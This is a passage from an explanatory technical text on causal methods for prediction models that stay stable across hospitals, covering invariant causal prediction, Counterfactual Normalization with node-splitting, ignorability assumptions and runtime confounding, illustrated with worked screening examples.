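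Environments can also be too different to compare. If one hospital gives only low doses and another gives only high ones, there are no patients on the same dose to compare between the two hospitals. Patel notes that stability is meaningful only for feature values that occur in all the environments being compared.

### A hidden confounder of T and its causes

Suppose hospitals prescribe different doses of a drug. The dose affects the drug's concentration in a patient's blood, which in turn affects T. Kidney function, which nobody recorded, affects both the concentration and T. The concentration is then a collider between dose and kidney function, so predicting T from the concentration alone is unstable across hospitals. The subsets that pass the stability test are {dose} and {dose, concentration}, and the search reports the dose, although the dose affects T only through the concentration.

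Peters and colleagues show that in a fairly wide class of cases, every reported feature is at least an indirect cause of T, even with hidden variables, if faithfulness holds and the tests make no errors. A reported feature can then be wrong only by being an indirect cause rather than a direct one. If the hospitals differed in something that changed the concentration directly, no subset would pass.

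For that case they propose a weaker test. It looks for weights that make the distribution of T minus the weighted sum of the features the same in every environment. This remainder may depend on the features. The test can find causes despite the hidden confounder, provided its distribution is the same in every environment. But ordinary regression no longer finds the right weights, and searching a grid of values takes time that grows exponentially with the number of features.

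A hidden confounder can also shift only after training. If the screening model is used in a town with more smokers, even the empty set is no longer stable, and no test on the training data could have revealed this.

### Too few data

A subset passes when the test fails to reject it, so a weak test passes most subsets. Even in the screening example, the faster test of Peters and colleagues would usually pass the pair of medication and blood pressure with 500 patients per hospital. A single regression on the pair, fitted to equal numbers of patients from both hospitals, has an error variance of 0.70 in one and 0.63 in the other, which is too small a difference to detect reliably with that many patients. The slower test would easily reject the pair, because a model fitted at w = 2 has nearly three times its usual squared error at w = −3.

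Such a mistake doesn't harm invariant causal prediction, which would have returned nothing anyway. But it misleads a developer who picks the passing subset that predicts best, because an unstable subset often has the lowest training error.

Patel's simulations show how much data a search can need. They use 1,000 features, four direct causes and five environments, and reduce the features to ten before testing. With a sample size of 500, the test wrongly passed an average of 0.8 of the ten single-feature subsets, so a rule that picks the smallest passing subset often chose a single feature. With 2,000, the test passed no single-feature subsets, but the rule still found exactly the right causes in only 38 per cent of runs. These rates are rough because there were only eight runs at each sample size. The features selected by the original linear version of invariant causal prediction overlapped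 with the true causes as much as those selected by Patel's more flexible method at 2,000, and more at smaller sample sizes.

The opposite mistake, rejecting the true set, is the one that breaks the guarantee of Peters and colleagues. Patel measured how often different tests make this mistake when their intended error rate is 5 per cent. One plausible test rejected the true direct causes in 49 per cent of trials with a linear mechanism, and another rejected them in every trial. Both fail because feature values differ greatly between environments, and the tests wrongly register this as a change in how T depends on the features. Patel's preferred test made the error in 6 to 9 per cent of trials.

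## How does a counterfactual version of a variable remove an unstable path?

In the screening example, a model restricted to stable observed variables has no inputs left, although meningitis lowers blood pressure by the same amount in every hospital. Subbaswamy and Saria's method, *Counterfactual Normalization*, recovers some of the lost information by estimating what each patient's blood pressure would have been without medication and predicting T from that value.

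### Blood pressure without the medication

The observed fall in blood pressure, Y, combines the effects of the illness and the drug, and the dose depends on local prescribing. If we subtract the drug's effect, the remainder depends only on the illness and noise.

In the linear version, Y = T + C + e4. To compute the counterfactual, we keep the patient's noise term, set the effect of C to zero and work out the result:

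Y(C = ∅) = T + e4 = Y − C

The symbol ∅, read as "null", means that the medication has no effect. For a new patient, the hospital knows neither T nor e4, but it can find their sum by subtracting C from Y. It can therefore compute the counterfactual before anyone makes a diagnosis.

One patient takes no beta blockers, and his blood pressure has fallen by 1 unit. Another takes a dose of 4, and hers has fallen by 5. Without medication, both pressures would have fallen by 1, so a model that uses the counterfactual value gives both patients the same prediction. An ordinary model trained at w = 2 predicts 0.55 for him and 1.27 for her, because patients on high doses in the training hospital are more likely to smoke.

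In practice, developers have to estimate the drug's effect. They fit the equation for Y to the training records, which include T, and then subtract the estimated effect of C from Y. The estimate is sound even though nobody recorded smoking, because smoking affects blood pressure only through T and C. If smoking also affected blood pressure directly, the estimate would be biased.

Subbaswamy and Saria also assume that the effects on Y are additive, so each parent's effect does not depend on the other parents. If beta blockers instead lowered blood pressure by 10 units in healthy people and by 20 in people with meningitis, the hospital would have to know who has meningitis before it could subtract the drug's effect. An interaction between the drug and age would be less of a problem, because the hospital knows each patient's age.

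Additive effects can be nonlinear. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) describes the method as assuming linear mechanisms, but the original simulations include a treatment whose effect decays exponentially.

### Splitting a node

To see what the subtraction does to the paths, we have to add the counterfactual to the graph. Subbaswamy and Saria's Algorithm 2, *node-splitting*, takes a variable Y and a set P of its observed parents, whose effects we want to remove:

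1. Add a new node, Y(P = ∅).
2. Delete the arrows into Y from every parent outside P.
3. Draw arrows from those parents to Y(P = ∅) instead.
4. Draw an arrow from Y(P = ∅) to Y.

In the screening example, P contains only C. After the split, T points to Y(C = ∅), and both Y(C = ∅) and C point to Y. The arrows from D to T and C do not change.

Before the split, the unstable path from blood pressure to T was Y ← C ← D → T, which has no collider. From the counterfactual, the same route is now

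Y(C = ∅) → Y ← C ← D → T.

Observed blood pressure, Y, is a collider on this path, so the path is inactive as long as the model does not use Y as an input. The only remaining active path between the counterfactual and T is the arrow T → Y(C = ∅), which is stable.

The model must therefore leave out both medication (C) and observed blood pressure (Y), the variables from which the hospital computes the counterfactual. Medication has its own unstable path, C ← D → T. Conditioning on observed blood pressure would open the collider, and a model that has both Y and Y − C can also recover C by subtraction.

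Node-splitting replaces the equation Y = T + C + e4 with two equations, Y(C = ∅) = T + e4 and Y = Y(C = ∅) + C. Together they generate the same data as the original equation, but Y no longer has its own noise term.

Richardson and Robins had earlier split the treatment node, rather than the outcome node, in *Single World Intervention Graphs*. Their graph replaces the observed outcome with the outcome under one chosen treatment. Subbaswamy and Saria keep both versions of the outcome in one graph because the observed one is the collider.

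Splitting a variable has a small drawback. Richardson and Robins point out that the path rules can miss independences when some variables in a graph are exact functions of others, as Y is after a split. The rules remain safe, because two variables with no active path between them are still independent. But two variables joined by an active path may also be independent, so a developer could discard a harmless variable.

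In *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe counterfactuals as more precise than interventions. An intervention on blood pressure would delete every arrow into it, including the useful one from T, while a counterfactual can remove the arrow from C and leave the others.

### Which unstable paths it can remove

Node-splitting works when the unstable path enters a variable through an observed parent. Suppose a vulnerable variable v has an observed parent X and an unstable path v ← X … T. After the split, the path from the counterfactual to T is v(X = ∅) → v ← X … T, which is closed because v is a collider.

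A counterfactual version of v does not remove an unstable path that leaves v through a child. If the path is v → X … T, the counterfactual v(∅) becomes a parent of v, and the path from it to T is v(∅) → v → X … T, a chain that stays active. Subtracting the causes of v cannot help, because the dependence comes from something that v affects.

Selection bias provides examples of both. In the local clinic version, where S marks the patients in the data, the unstable path from blood pressure is Y ← C → S ← T. It enters blood pressure through medication, so subtracting the drug's effect removes the path. The developer can still estimate that effect from the selected patients, because selection depends only on C and T and the equation for Y already contains both. Subtraction does not work for medication itself, because its unstable path leaves through its child S.

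Now suppose a hospital admits patients partly because of low blood pressure and partly because of other signs of meningitis. This creates the path Y → S ← T. Removing the effect of medication does not close this path, because a patient whose blood pressure would have been low without the drug is still more likely to be admitted.

A counterfactual variable also cannot remove a path that enters through an unobserved parent. If smoking lowered blood pressure directly, the path Y ← D → T would enter through smoking, a parent of blood pressure, and the hospital could not subtract the effect of smoking without knowing who smokes.

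### Reconsidering the removed variables

Algorithm 1, which removes vulnerable variables in order of path length, leaves a stable set and a list of removed variables. Algorithm 3 goes through that list in reverse causal order, considering effects before their causes. It treats each variable v as follows:

1. If v has no active stable path to T, discard it.
2. If v has an active stable path and no active unstable one, put it back unchanged.
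3. If all of its active unstable paths enter through observed parents, split the node and add the counterfactual.
4. Otherwise, discard it.

Whether a path is active depends on the current conditioning set. After processing the last variable, the algorithm also drops any input that has no active stable path to T.

The second rule is needed because Algorithm 1 can remove a variable whose unstable path closes later. In the earlier vaccine example, Algorithm 3 checks fever first and discards it because its unstable path enters through unrecorded frailty. With fever out of the model, vaccination has no active unstable path, so the algorithm puts vaccination back.

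In the larger screening graph, Algorithm 1 kept age, X, and removed the chronic condition C, the treatment A and blood pressure Y. Algorithm 3 then does the following:

| Variable | Active stable path | Active unstable paths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y | T → Y | through C and through A | add Y(C = ∅, A = ∅) |
| A | none | T ← D → C → A | discard |
| C | none | T ← D → C | discard |

The final inputs are age and Y(C = ∅, A = ∅), the blood pressure the patient would have had with neither heart disease nor the treatment. Removing only the effect of treatment would not be enough, because heart disease also affects blood pressure directly, and its relationship with smoking varies between hospitals.

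Age is useful here because it is a risk factor for T and explains part of a patient's blood pressure. Subbaswamy and Saria note that one could also subtract the effect of age from blood pressure. This would not change the predictions of a linear regression that already includes age, because the regression can make the same adjustment.

The order in which the algorithm considers variables matters because adding a counterfactual can make one of its parents useful. Suppose one of the removed variables is salt intake, which affects blood pressure and has no other connection to T. If the algorithm considered salt intake first, it would find no active path to T and discard the variable. Once the counterfactual blood pressure is an input, the path from salt intake through blood pressure to T is active, and knowing salt intake helps show how much of a change in blood pressure is due to illness.

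### Is the final set always stable?

Theorem 2 of the same paper states that Algorithm 3 never activates an unstable path. The proof uses the fact that adding an input can open a path only at a collider, which must be the new input itself or one of its ancestors. In both cases, a path leads from the new input back through the collider towards T. If this path were unstable, the new input would have had an active unstable path of its own, and the algorithm would not have added it in that form. When the new input is a counterfactual, node-splitting has already cut off the parents that lay on such paths.

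The proof overlooks the other side of the collider, which can lead to a variable already in the set. Suppose that vaccination prevents meningitis and is already an input. Unrecorded frailty affects both vaccination and blood pressure, and hospitals differ in how readily they vaccinate frail people. The path from blood pressure through frailty and vaccination to T is inactive, because vaccination is an input and blocks the chain. The algorithm therefore subtracts only the effect of medication and adds Y(C = ∅). But this opens the path

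vaccination ← frailty → Y(C = ∅) ← T.

The resulting model is unstable because frailty is an alternative explanation for a patient's low blood pressure, and how well vaccination status predicts frailty depends on local policy.

In this small graph, the full method avoids the problem because Algorithm 1 removes vaccination too. Algorithm 3 then rejects the counterfactual and restores vaccination alone. The problem can still occur in a larger graph. If frailty affects blood pressure through a second unrecorded variable that also affects another recorded measurement, the path to vaccination is one arrow longer. Algorithm 1 then removes blood pressure before reaching vaccination, which it keeps, and Algorithm 3 adds the counterfactual. A developer can catch such cases by checking the final set again for active unstable paths. The screening graphs pass this check.

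### The running example in numbers

In the linear example, the counterfactual Y − C equals T + e4. T has variance 2 and e4 has variance 1, so the best prediction of T is (2/3)(Y − C), with a mean squared error of 2/3. This calculation does not involve the prescribing policy w, so the error is the same in all hospitals that differ only in w.

A regression on medication and blood pressure in the training hospital, where w = 2, gives the ordinary predictor

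(6/11)Y − (4/11)C = (6/11)(Y − C) + (2/11)C.

The second form separates the two sources of information. The term (6/11)(Y − C) uses the untreated blood pressure. The term (2/11)C raises the prediction for patients on high doses, because they are more likely to smoke. If we substitute the equations for Y, C and T, the prediction error is

[(5 − 2w)e1 + 5e2 − 2e3 − 6e4] / 11.

The noise terms are independent with variance 1, so the mean squared error is ((5 − 2w)² + 65)/121. The table compares it with the errors of four other predictors, all fitted at w = 2:

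| Inputs | Prediction | w = 2 | w = 0 | w = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Blood pressure | Y/3 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 3.44 |
| Medication and blood pressure | (6/11)Y − (4/11)C | 0.55 | 0.74 | 1.54 |
| Untreated blood pressure | (2/3)(Y − C) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Smoking, medication and blood pressure | (D + Y − C)/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The ordinary predictor has a lower error than the counterfactual one only when w is between about 0.52 and 4.48. Outside that range, the ordinary predictor's error grows with the square of the change in policy. The worst choice at w = −3 is to drop the medication variable and keep blood pressure, because the model then cannot separate a fall in blood pressure caused by the drug from one caused by illness.

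The predictor in the last row can be used only if the hospital records smoking. Its error is 0.50, compared with 0.67 for the counterfactual predictor, because smoking is a cause of T and so provides stable information. The counterfactual predictor removes the instability but does not recover this information.

Subbaswamy and Saria found the same pattern in their simulation, with 30,000 samples per environment. The errors of the counterfactual model and of a model given smoking stayed flat as the policy changed, while the ordinary model's error rose roughly quadratically.

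Subbaswamy and colleagues prove a more general version for linear models with normal noise and mean-zero variables. If the conditional distribution is stable, the mean squared error is the same in every environment. Normality makes T equally hard to predict at every value of the inputs, so a different mix of patients does not change the average error.

But the counterfactual predictor is stable only against changes in prescribing. If smoking varied more in the new population, so that the variance of D rose from 1 to 4, the error would rise from 0.67 to 1. *Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases* (Chaibub Neto, Snyder and colleagues, 2020) also shows that the error of this kind of predictor depends on the variance of the target.

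### Two ways to get the adjustment wrong

A common shortcut, *linear residualisation*, is to regress the feature on the variable to be removed, without including T, and keep the residual. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization* (Chaibub Neto, 2020) compares this with an adjustment based on a regression that includes T. The paper considers tasks in which the target causes the features, as meningitis causes low blood pressure.

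In the running example's training hospital, regressing Y on C alone gives a slope of 1.4, although the drug's true effect is 1. The extra 0.4 arises because patients on higher doses tend to be sicker. Subtracting 1.4C from Y leaves the residual T − 0.4C + e4. This removes part of the illness's effect and leaves a medication term with a negative coefficient.

A predictor based on this residual has an error of 1.35 in the training hospital, about twice that of the counterfactual predictor. It is also unstable, with an error that falls to 0.59 at w = −3, where the leftover medication term happens to help, and rises to 2.94 at w = 5.

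Chaibub Neto proves that, with enough data, a residualised feature never has a stronger covariance with the target than the counterfactual feature. With a single confounder, residualisation multiplies the covariance by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the confounder and the target. In the example r² is 0.4, so the covariance with T falls from 2 to 1.2. The result holds even if the true relationships are not linear. Chaibub Neto also proves, but only for some special cases, that the counterfactual feature gives a lower prediction error, and he conjectures that it does so in the rest. In his simulations that used the wrong equation, predictions from the counterfactual features still depended on the confounder.

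The other mistake is to adjust the training data but not the data of new patients. Chaibub Neto and colleagues show that this leaves the predictions unstable, because a prediction depends on the new patient's features as well as on the fitted coefficients. If a hospital trained a model on Y − C and applied it to unadjusted blood pressure, its prediction would be (2/3)Y. The error would be 6.4 at w = −3, and even in the training hospital it would be 2, no better than ignoring the features.

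They also tested this on accelerometer data from a Parkinson's disease study, reversing the association between age and the disease in one of the test sets. Adjusting both the training and test features led to a considerably smaller loss of performance than adjusting only the training data.

Their adjustment uses the same formula as Counterfactual Normalization when the confounders affect T, and both T and the confounders affect every feature. At least for linear models, it doesn't require the full causal graph, because the developer only has to say which variables are confounders. Both methods need the confounders' values for new patients, so a hospital that doesn't know what medication a patient takes can't compute their untreated blood pressure.

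### Two simulated hospitals

Subbaswamy and Saria tested the method on a simulated diagnosis problem with a yes/no target. They used the larger screening graph without age, and A is now the time since treatment, on a scale from 0 to 24. The equation for blood pressure is the same in both hospitals:

Y = −0.5T − 0.3C + 2exp(−0.08A) + noise

Here, Y is blood pressure itself rather than its fall. The illness lowers Y by 0.5 and a treatment just given raises it by 2, so treatment can easily hide the drop the illness causes. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2.

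In both hospitals, smokers have T with probability 0.7 and non-smokers with probability 0.1. In the first, 90 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of non-smokers have the chronic condition. In the second, these percentages are reversed. As a result, 64 per cent of chronic patients have T in the first hospital and only 16 per cent in the second. Patients with the chronic condition also tend to have been treated more recently in the first hospital, but treatment timing is unrelated to the condition in the second.

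The researchers trained three logistic regressions on 1,600 patients from the first hospital, then tested them on 400 other patients from that hospital and 1,000 from the second.

They measured accuracy with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (*AUROC*), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with T than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

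| Inputs | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Y, A and C (baseline) | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Y(A = ∅, C = ∅) | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Y(A = ∅, C = ∅), Y, A and C | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The baseline ranks about one pair in 20 wrongly in the first hospital and one in five in the second. The counterfactual model does equally well in both, and the rise in its score from 0.96 to 0.97 is within what chance would produce in samples of this size. The score matches the equation, in which untreated blood pressure is 0.5 lower on average in patients with T, and noise gives the difference between two patients a standard deviation of about 0.28. The patient with T therefore has the lower value about 96 per cent of the time, whatever the hospital's policies.

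Adding a counterfactual does not protect a model that keeps the vulnerable variables. The model with all four inputs does slightly better than the counterfactual model in the hospital where it was trained, but it loses accuracy in the second hospital because it still uses the relationship between T and the chronic condition.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the baseline. The counterfactual is a function of Y, A and C, so a flexible enough model with these three inputs should do at least as well in the first hospital as one that uses the counterfactual. The baseline scored lower there, probably because an ordinary logistic regression treats the effect of time as a straight line, while the fitted equation for blood pressure contained the correct exponential curve. The model with all four inputs gets that curve from the counterfactual, and it lost only 0.05 in the second hospital, compared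 with 0.15 for the baseline. Much of the baseline's loss may therefore come from its poor correction for treatment, which makes it rely more on the chronic condition.

The simulation also gave the method the correct graph and form of the equation. When the researchers added enough random error to the counterfactual values, the model that kept the vulnerable variables did better in the second hospital.

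### Why the patients become easier to tell apart

Subtracting the effects of other causes also removes variation that is unrelated to T. In the linear example, blood pressure among equally ill patients in the training hospital has a variance of 4, mostly because their doses differ. Their untreated blood pressure has a variance of only 1, so a given difference in illness is easier to detect.

For a yes/no target, *Fisher's discriminant ratio* measures how well a single feature separates the two groups. It is the squared difference between the group means divided by the sum of the group variances:

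(μ1 − μ2)² / (σ1² + σ2²)

In the simulated first hospital, the groups differ by 0.5 in untreated blood pressure, and each has a variance of 0.04. The ratio is therefore 0.25/0.08, or about 3.1, close to the 3.13 that Subbaswamy and Saria report. Before the adjustment, the best single feature is the chronic condition, with a ratio of 0.66, but its relationship with T reverses in the second hospital.

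Two other measures are based on distances between patients. The first connects all patients in a network with the smallest possible total length and measures the share linked to someone from the other group, which fell from 56 to 22 per cent. The second divides the average distance to the nearest patient in the same group by the average distance to the nearest patient in the other group, and it fell from 0.10 to 0.02. These two results are harder to interpret because distances depend on the number and scale of the features, and the baseline has three features while the counterfactual model has one.

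The counterfactual contains no more information than the variables used to compute it, even when it gives better separation. In the linear example, the ordinary predictor has the lower error in the training hospital. The counterfactual helps because a simple model can use the information without having to learn how treatment and chronic disease affect blood pressure. Subbaswamy and Saria suggest that doctors may also find the result easier to understand, since "the blood pressure if the patient had not been treated" has a clear medical meaning. They had not yet tested this with users.

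## Which confounders must be observed, and what happens when one is not?

Counterfactual Normalization is stable in the screening example because the hospital correctly subtracts the drug's effect from each patient's fall in blood pressure. The hospital has to estimate that effect from records in which doctors chose the doses. If something unrecorded influenced both the dose and the blood pressure, the estimate will be wrong.

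### Consistency and ignorability

*Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (Schulam and Saria, 2017) states two assumptions under which counterfactuals can be inferred from such records. Let A be an action, such as sending a patient to intensive care, and let X be the recorded features. T(a) is the value T would have if the patient received action a.

- **Consistency**: if A = a, then T = T(a).
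- **Conditional ignorability**: T(a) is independent of A given X, for every action a.

Consistency means that the recorded outcome of a patient who went to intensive care is the outcome T(a) for that action. It fails if one label covers several treatments, or if treating one patient affects another, for example by taking the last free bed.

Ignorability, also called no unobserved confounding, is the assumption that patients with the same recorded features have the same prospects under an action whether or not they received it. In the pneumonia example, this assumption fails if doctors send the sickest patients to intensive care and the records don't include severity.

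The two assumptions give

p(T(a) | X) = p(T(a) | X, A = a) = p(T | X, A = a).

The first equality follows from ignorability and the second from consistency. The last expression contains only recorded quantities, so an ordinary model can learn it. Learning it also requires *positivity*, meaning that some patients of every kind received the action. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) warns that estimates become unreliable without comparable treated and untreated cases.

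Schulam and Saria note that data cannot test these assumptions. A patient who stayed on an ordinary ward has no recorded outcome under intensive care, so nobody can check whether such patients would have done as well in intensive care as the patients who went. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) describes ignorability as probably its method's most stringent assumption, but argues that ignoring treatment effects is just as serious a limitation.

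### Predicting the outcome under a chosen action

A doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs to know the patient's risk without treatment. An ordinary model predicts the risk under whatever treatment similar patients usually received in the training hospital, so Schulam and Saria instead predict T(∅), the outcome if the doctor does nothing. They point out that training only on untreated patients would not solve the problem, because doctors did not choose at random whom to leave untreated.

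Their model, the *counterfactual Gaussian process*, predicts how a measurement will develop over time under a planned sequence of treatments. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves. The model estimates the effect of each treatment on the curve, so a user can predict how the measurement would develop if no further treatments were given.

Because treatments come at irregular times, ignorability requires that, given the recorded history, neither the choice of treatment nor its timing depends on unrecorded information that predicts later outcomes. The times of measurement must also be uninformative given that history. A nurse who takes an extra reading because a patient looks pale would violate this assumption, unless the records mention the paleness.

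Schulam and Saria tested the model on simulated patients whose health marker either declines, declines and then stabilises, or stays stable over 24 hours. Each treatment raises the marker for two hours. Using the first 12 hours of data, the models predict which patients would end below a threshold without further treatment.

The training data came from three treatment policies. Policy A treats patients more often when their recent marker values are low, and policy B does so when they are high. Policy C also depends on which of the three courses the patient is on, which nobody recorded. The course affects both treatment and outcome, so it is an unobserved confounder. All models were tested on the same patients:

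| Training policy | Ordinary model, AUROC | Counterfactual model, AUROC | Ordinary model, change in risk score | Counterfactual model, change in risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.853 | 0.872 | – | – |
| B | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.083 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.806 | 0.829 | 0.162 | 0.128 |

The last two columns show the average difference between a patient's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score the same model gives that patient when trained under policy A. The counterfactual model gives almost the same scores under A and B. Under C, it loses this stability, though it still separates the patients slightly better than the ordinary model. The rank correlation between its scores under A and C is 0.56, which is even lower than the ordinary model's 0.64.

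They also applied the model to 428 intensive care patients with kidney problems to predict how a blood marker would have changed under different dialysis schedules. They could measure the model's accuracy only for the schedules the patients had actually followed. They write that testing the counterfactual predictions would require new experimental data.

### Which common causes may stay unrecorded

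In the screening hospital, treating medication as the action would violate ignorability. Beta blockers do not affect meningitis, so T(c) equals T and averages 0 at every dose c. But in the linear example's training hospital, patients on a dose of 4 have an average T of 1.6 because they tend to smoke more. Schulam and Saria's approach would need a record of smoking to correct for this.

Counterfactual Normalization needs ignorability for medication and blood pressure instead:

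Y(c) is independent of C given T.

Here, Y(c) is the fall in blood pressure a patient would have at dose c. The condition holds in the screening graph because smoking affects blood pressure only through medication and meningitis, and the regression of Y on T and C holds meningitis fixed.

An unrecorded common cause of medication and illness is therefore harmless for this step, but an unrecorded common cause of medication and blood pressure biases the regression. If doctors give lower doses to patients with a kidney disease that also affects blood pressure, and the disease isn't recorded, the estimated effect of the drug will include part of the disease's effect.

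An unrecorded common cause of illness and blood pressure also distorts the estimate, even if it has no influence on the dose. Suppose that in the linear example the noise e2 in the equation for T is a genetic factor, and that each unit of it also adds one unit to the fall in blood pressure. T is a collider between this factor and smoking. Among equally ill patients, those on high doses are more likely to smoke, so their illness is less likely to be genetic and they get less of the extra fall. The regression therefore estimates the drug's effect as 2/3 instead of 1.

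Subbaswamy and Saria's method replaces one assumption about confounding with another. It allows smoking, the confounder that made the ordinary predictor unstable, to go unrecorded, but it requires that no unrecorded variable affect both blood pressure and any of the causes in the blood pressure equation, including T.

Selecting patients on C and T, as in the local clinic example, does not change the equation for Y, but selecting them on blood pressure does. For example, if the linear training data include only patients with an above-average fall in blood pressure, and the noise is normal, the regression estimates the drug's effect at about 0.87. Patients with little illness and a low dose are included only if their noise term is high, which makes both causes look weaker than they are.

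### Why the effects must be additive

Ignorability is enough to estimate the average effect of a drug. To compute what one patient's blood pressure would have been, the hospital also needs to know the drug's effect on that patient.

Counterfactual Normalization therefore assumes the form

Y = g(C) + h(T) + noise,

so that the hospital can subtract g(C) without knowing T.

In the earlier example, the drug lowered blood pressure by 10 units in healthy people and by 20 in people with meningitis. A treated patient with a blood pressure of 85 would therefore have had a value of 95 or 105 without the drug, depending on the diagnosis. Subtracting an average effect gives the wrong value in both cases. The size of the error also depends on the dose, so the prescribing policy again affects the predictions.

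Changing the scale sometimes removes an interaction. If the drug, the illness and the noise each change blood pressure by a percentage, their effects multiply, and taking logarithms makes them additive. This does not help if the drug works differently in people with the illness.

### When smoking also affects blood pressure

Smoking might itself raise blood pressure and so reduce the fall that Y measures. In the linear example, the equation for Y would then be

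Y = T + C − D + e4,

while the other equations stay the same. Smoking is now an unrecorded common cause of medication and blood pressure.

A developer who doesn't know this regresses Y on T and C in the training hospital, where w = 2, and gets coefficients of 5/6 for T and 2/3 for C. Among equally ill patients, each extra unit of the drug goes with 1/3 unit more smoking on average. The extra smoking cancels 1/3 unit of the fall, so the drug looks a third weaker than it is.

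The developer then subtracts too little. The adjusted value is

Y − (2/3)C = T + (1/3)C − D + e4,

which still contains a third of the dose. Fitted at w = 2, the prediction is (15/23)(Y − (2/3)C), with a mean squared error of

((23 − 5w)² + 314)/529.

The table compares this with three alternatives:

| Predictor | w = 2 | w = 0 | w = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inputs | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary, Y/2 − C/10 | 0.70 | 1.66 | 5.50 |
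| Adjusted with the estimated effect, 2/3 | 0.91 | 1.59 | 3.32 |
| Adjusted with the true effect, (Y − C)/2 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

With the estimated effect, the adjusted predictor does better at w = −3 than the ordinary one, but worse than predicting the average for everyone. With the true effect, the adjustment gives Y − C = e2 + e4, which does not depend on the policy w. A developer might know the true effect from a randomised trial.

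No one could detect the mistake from the training hospital's records. If the noise is normal, T, C and Y have exactly the same distribution there as in a hospital where smoking has no direct effect on blood pressure, the drug's effect really is 2/3 and the illness's effect is 5/6. The wrong adjustment would also look better when tested on held-out patients from the training hospital, where its error is 0.91 and the right adjustment's is 1.50.

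Records with diagnoses from a second hospital could reveal it. At w = −3, the same regression gives a drug effect of 1.27 instead of 0.67. If the equation for Y were complete and stable, the two estimates would agree apart from sampling error. Agreement would not prove that the equation is complete, because the two hospitals might have similar policies.

The mistake is in the developer's assumed graph, which omits the arrow from D to Y. With that arrow, the algorithm would have found the path Y ← D → T, which node-splitting cannot remove because smoking is unrecorded. The algorithm would then have discarded blood pressure and predicted the average for everyone, with an error of 2.

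But the last row of the table shows that Subbaswamy and Saria's rule against every path through an unobserved variable is too cautious. It excludes the path Y ← D → T, which is stable in this example because smoking has the same effects on illness and blood pressure in every hospital. The later scheme of Subbaswamy and colleagues would mark only D → C as unstable and allow the developer to use Y − C.

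The cautious rule still protects a developer who has only the training records. Smoking's direct effect on blood pressure creates the stable path but also biases the estimate of the drug's effect, so the hospital cannot compute the stable input Y − C without outside information.

### How accurate the counterfactual values must be

Subbaswamy and Saria used their simulation of two hospitals to test what happens when the counterfactual values contain errors. They added normally distributed noise to each patient's true counterfactual blood pressure, with a standard deviation that rose from 0.05 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and repeated each setting 50 times. They compared a model that used only the counterfactual with one that also used observed blood pressure, treatment and the chronic condition.

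The model with all the variables was always more accurate in the hospital where it was trained. In the second hospital, the counterfactual model was more accurate as long as the errors in its input were small, and less accurate once they were large.

Under the simulation's equations, extra noise with a standard deviation of about 0.37 lowers the counterfactual model's AUROC from 0.96 to 0.80, the same as the ordinary baseline model's score in the second hospital. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowers it to 0.64.

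This experiment tests only random noise. The noise is unrelated to medication, so the counterfactual model loses accuracy but remains equally accurate in both hospitals. A biased estimate of the drug's effect leaves the adjusted value partly dependent on medication, which makes the model unstable. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what an unrecorded confounder would do.

### Using a randomised trial

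A randomised trial assigns doses by chance, so smokers and non-smokers receive the same doses on average. For the screening model, the trial only has to measure the drug's effect on blood pressure, so it can be much smaller and shorter than a trial with meningitis as the outcome.

The estimate still has to be fairly precise. In the confounded example, subtracting 0.9C instead of C gives errors of 1.30 at w = 2 and 1.90 at w = −3, so most of the gain over using no inputs disappears at w = −3. A trial comparing doses of 0 and 1 would need about 400 patients in each group to estimate the effect with a standard error of 0.1. The drug must also have the same effect on trial participants as on the hospital's patients, but participants are often younger and healthier.

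Recent work tries to learn more from small trials by combining them with hospital records. *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimation Under Hidden Confounders* (2025) assumes that researchers have detailed observational records but only the outcomes of a small trial, not the participants' other features. It requires the outcomes predicted from the records to have the same distribution as those observed in the trial.

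*Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2026) considers a trial with known treatment probabilities, alongside observational data in which an unmeasured confounder affects both treatment and outcome. The trial alone gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect in the trial population, so the observational data are useful only if they make that estimate more precise without biasing it. This paper estimates treatment effects, so a developer would still have to build the stable predictor from the result.

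### Confounders recorded only in the training data

Sometimes a hospital can record a confounder for past patients but cannot use it for new ones. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020) call this *runtime confounding* in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*. Ignorability holds given all the variables in the training data, but fails given only the variables available when the model makes a prediction.

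In the confounded screening example, suppose the hospital surveys its past patients about smoking. A regression of Y on T, C and D then gives the correct drug effect of 1. For new patients, the model needs only (Y − C)/2, so the hospital doesn't have to ask them whether they smoke. The error is 1.5 under any prescribing policy.

Coston and colleagues study the more common case in which the goal is to predict the outcome under a chosen action. Their main example is a child welfare hotline, where a call worker decides which allegations to investigate. The content of the call affects this decision, but the agency's software cannot process it in real time. Race may also have affected past decisions, but the agency does not want to use it as an input.

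Let V be the features available for new cases and H the confounders recorded only in training. The target is the average of T(a) for given V. Under ignorability, consistency and positivity, this equals

E[T(a) | V] = E[ E[T | A = a, V, H] | V ].

This formula leads to a method with two steps, which they call the *plug-in* approach:

1. Using the cases that received action a, fit a model that predicts T from V and H.
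2. Use that model to predict T for every training case, then fit a second model that predicts these predictions from V alone.

Invented numbers for the pneumonia example show the difference from ordinary practice. Among patients with the same age and medical history, 80 per cent have mild pneumonia and 20 per cent have severe pneumonia. On an ordinary ward, 5 per cent of the mild cases and 40 per cent of the severe ones would die. Doctors keep 90 per cent of the mild cases on the ward but only 25 per cent of the severe ones.

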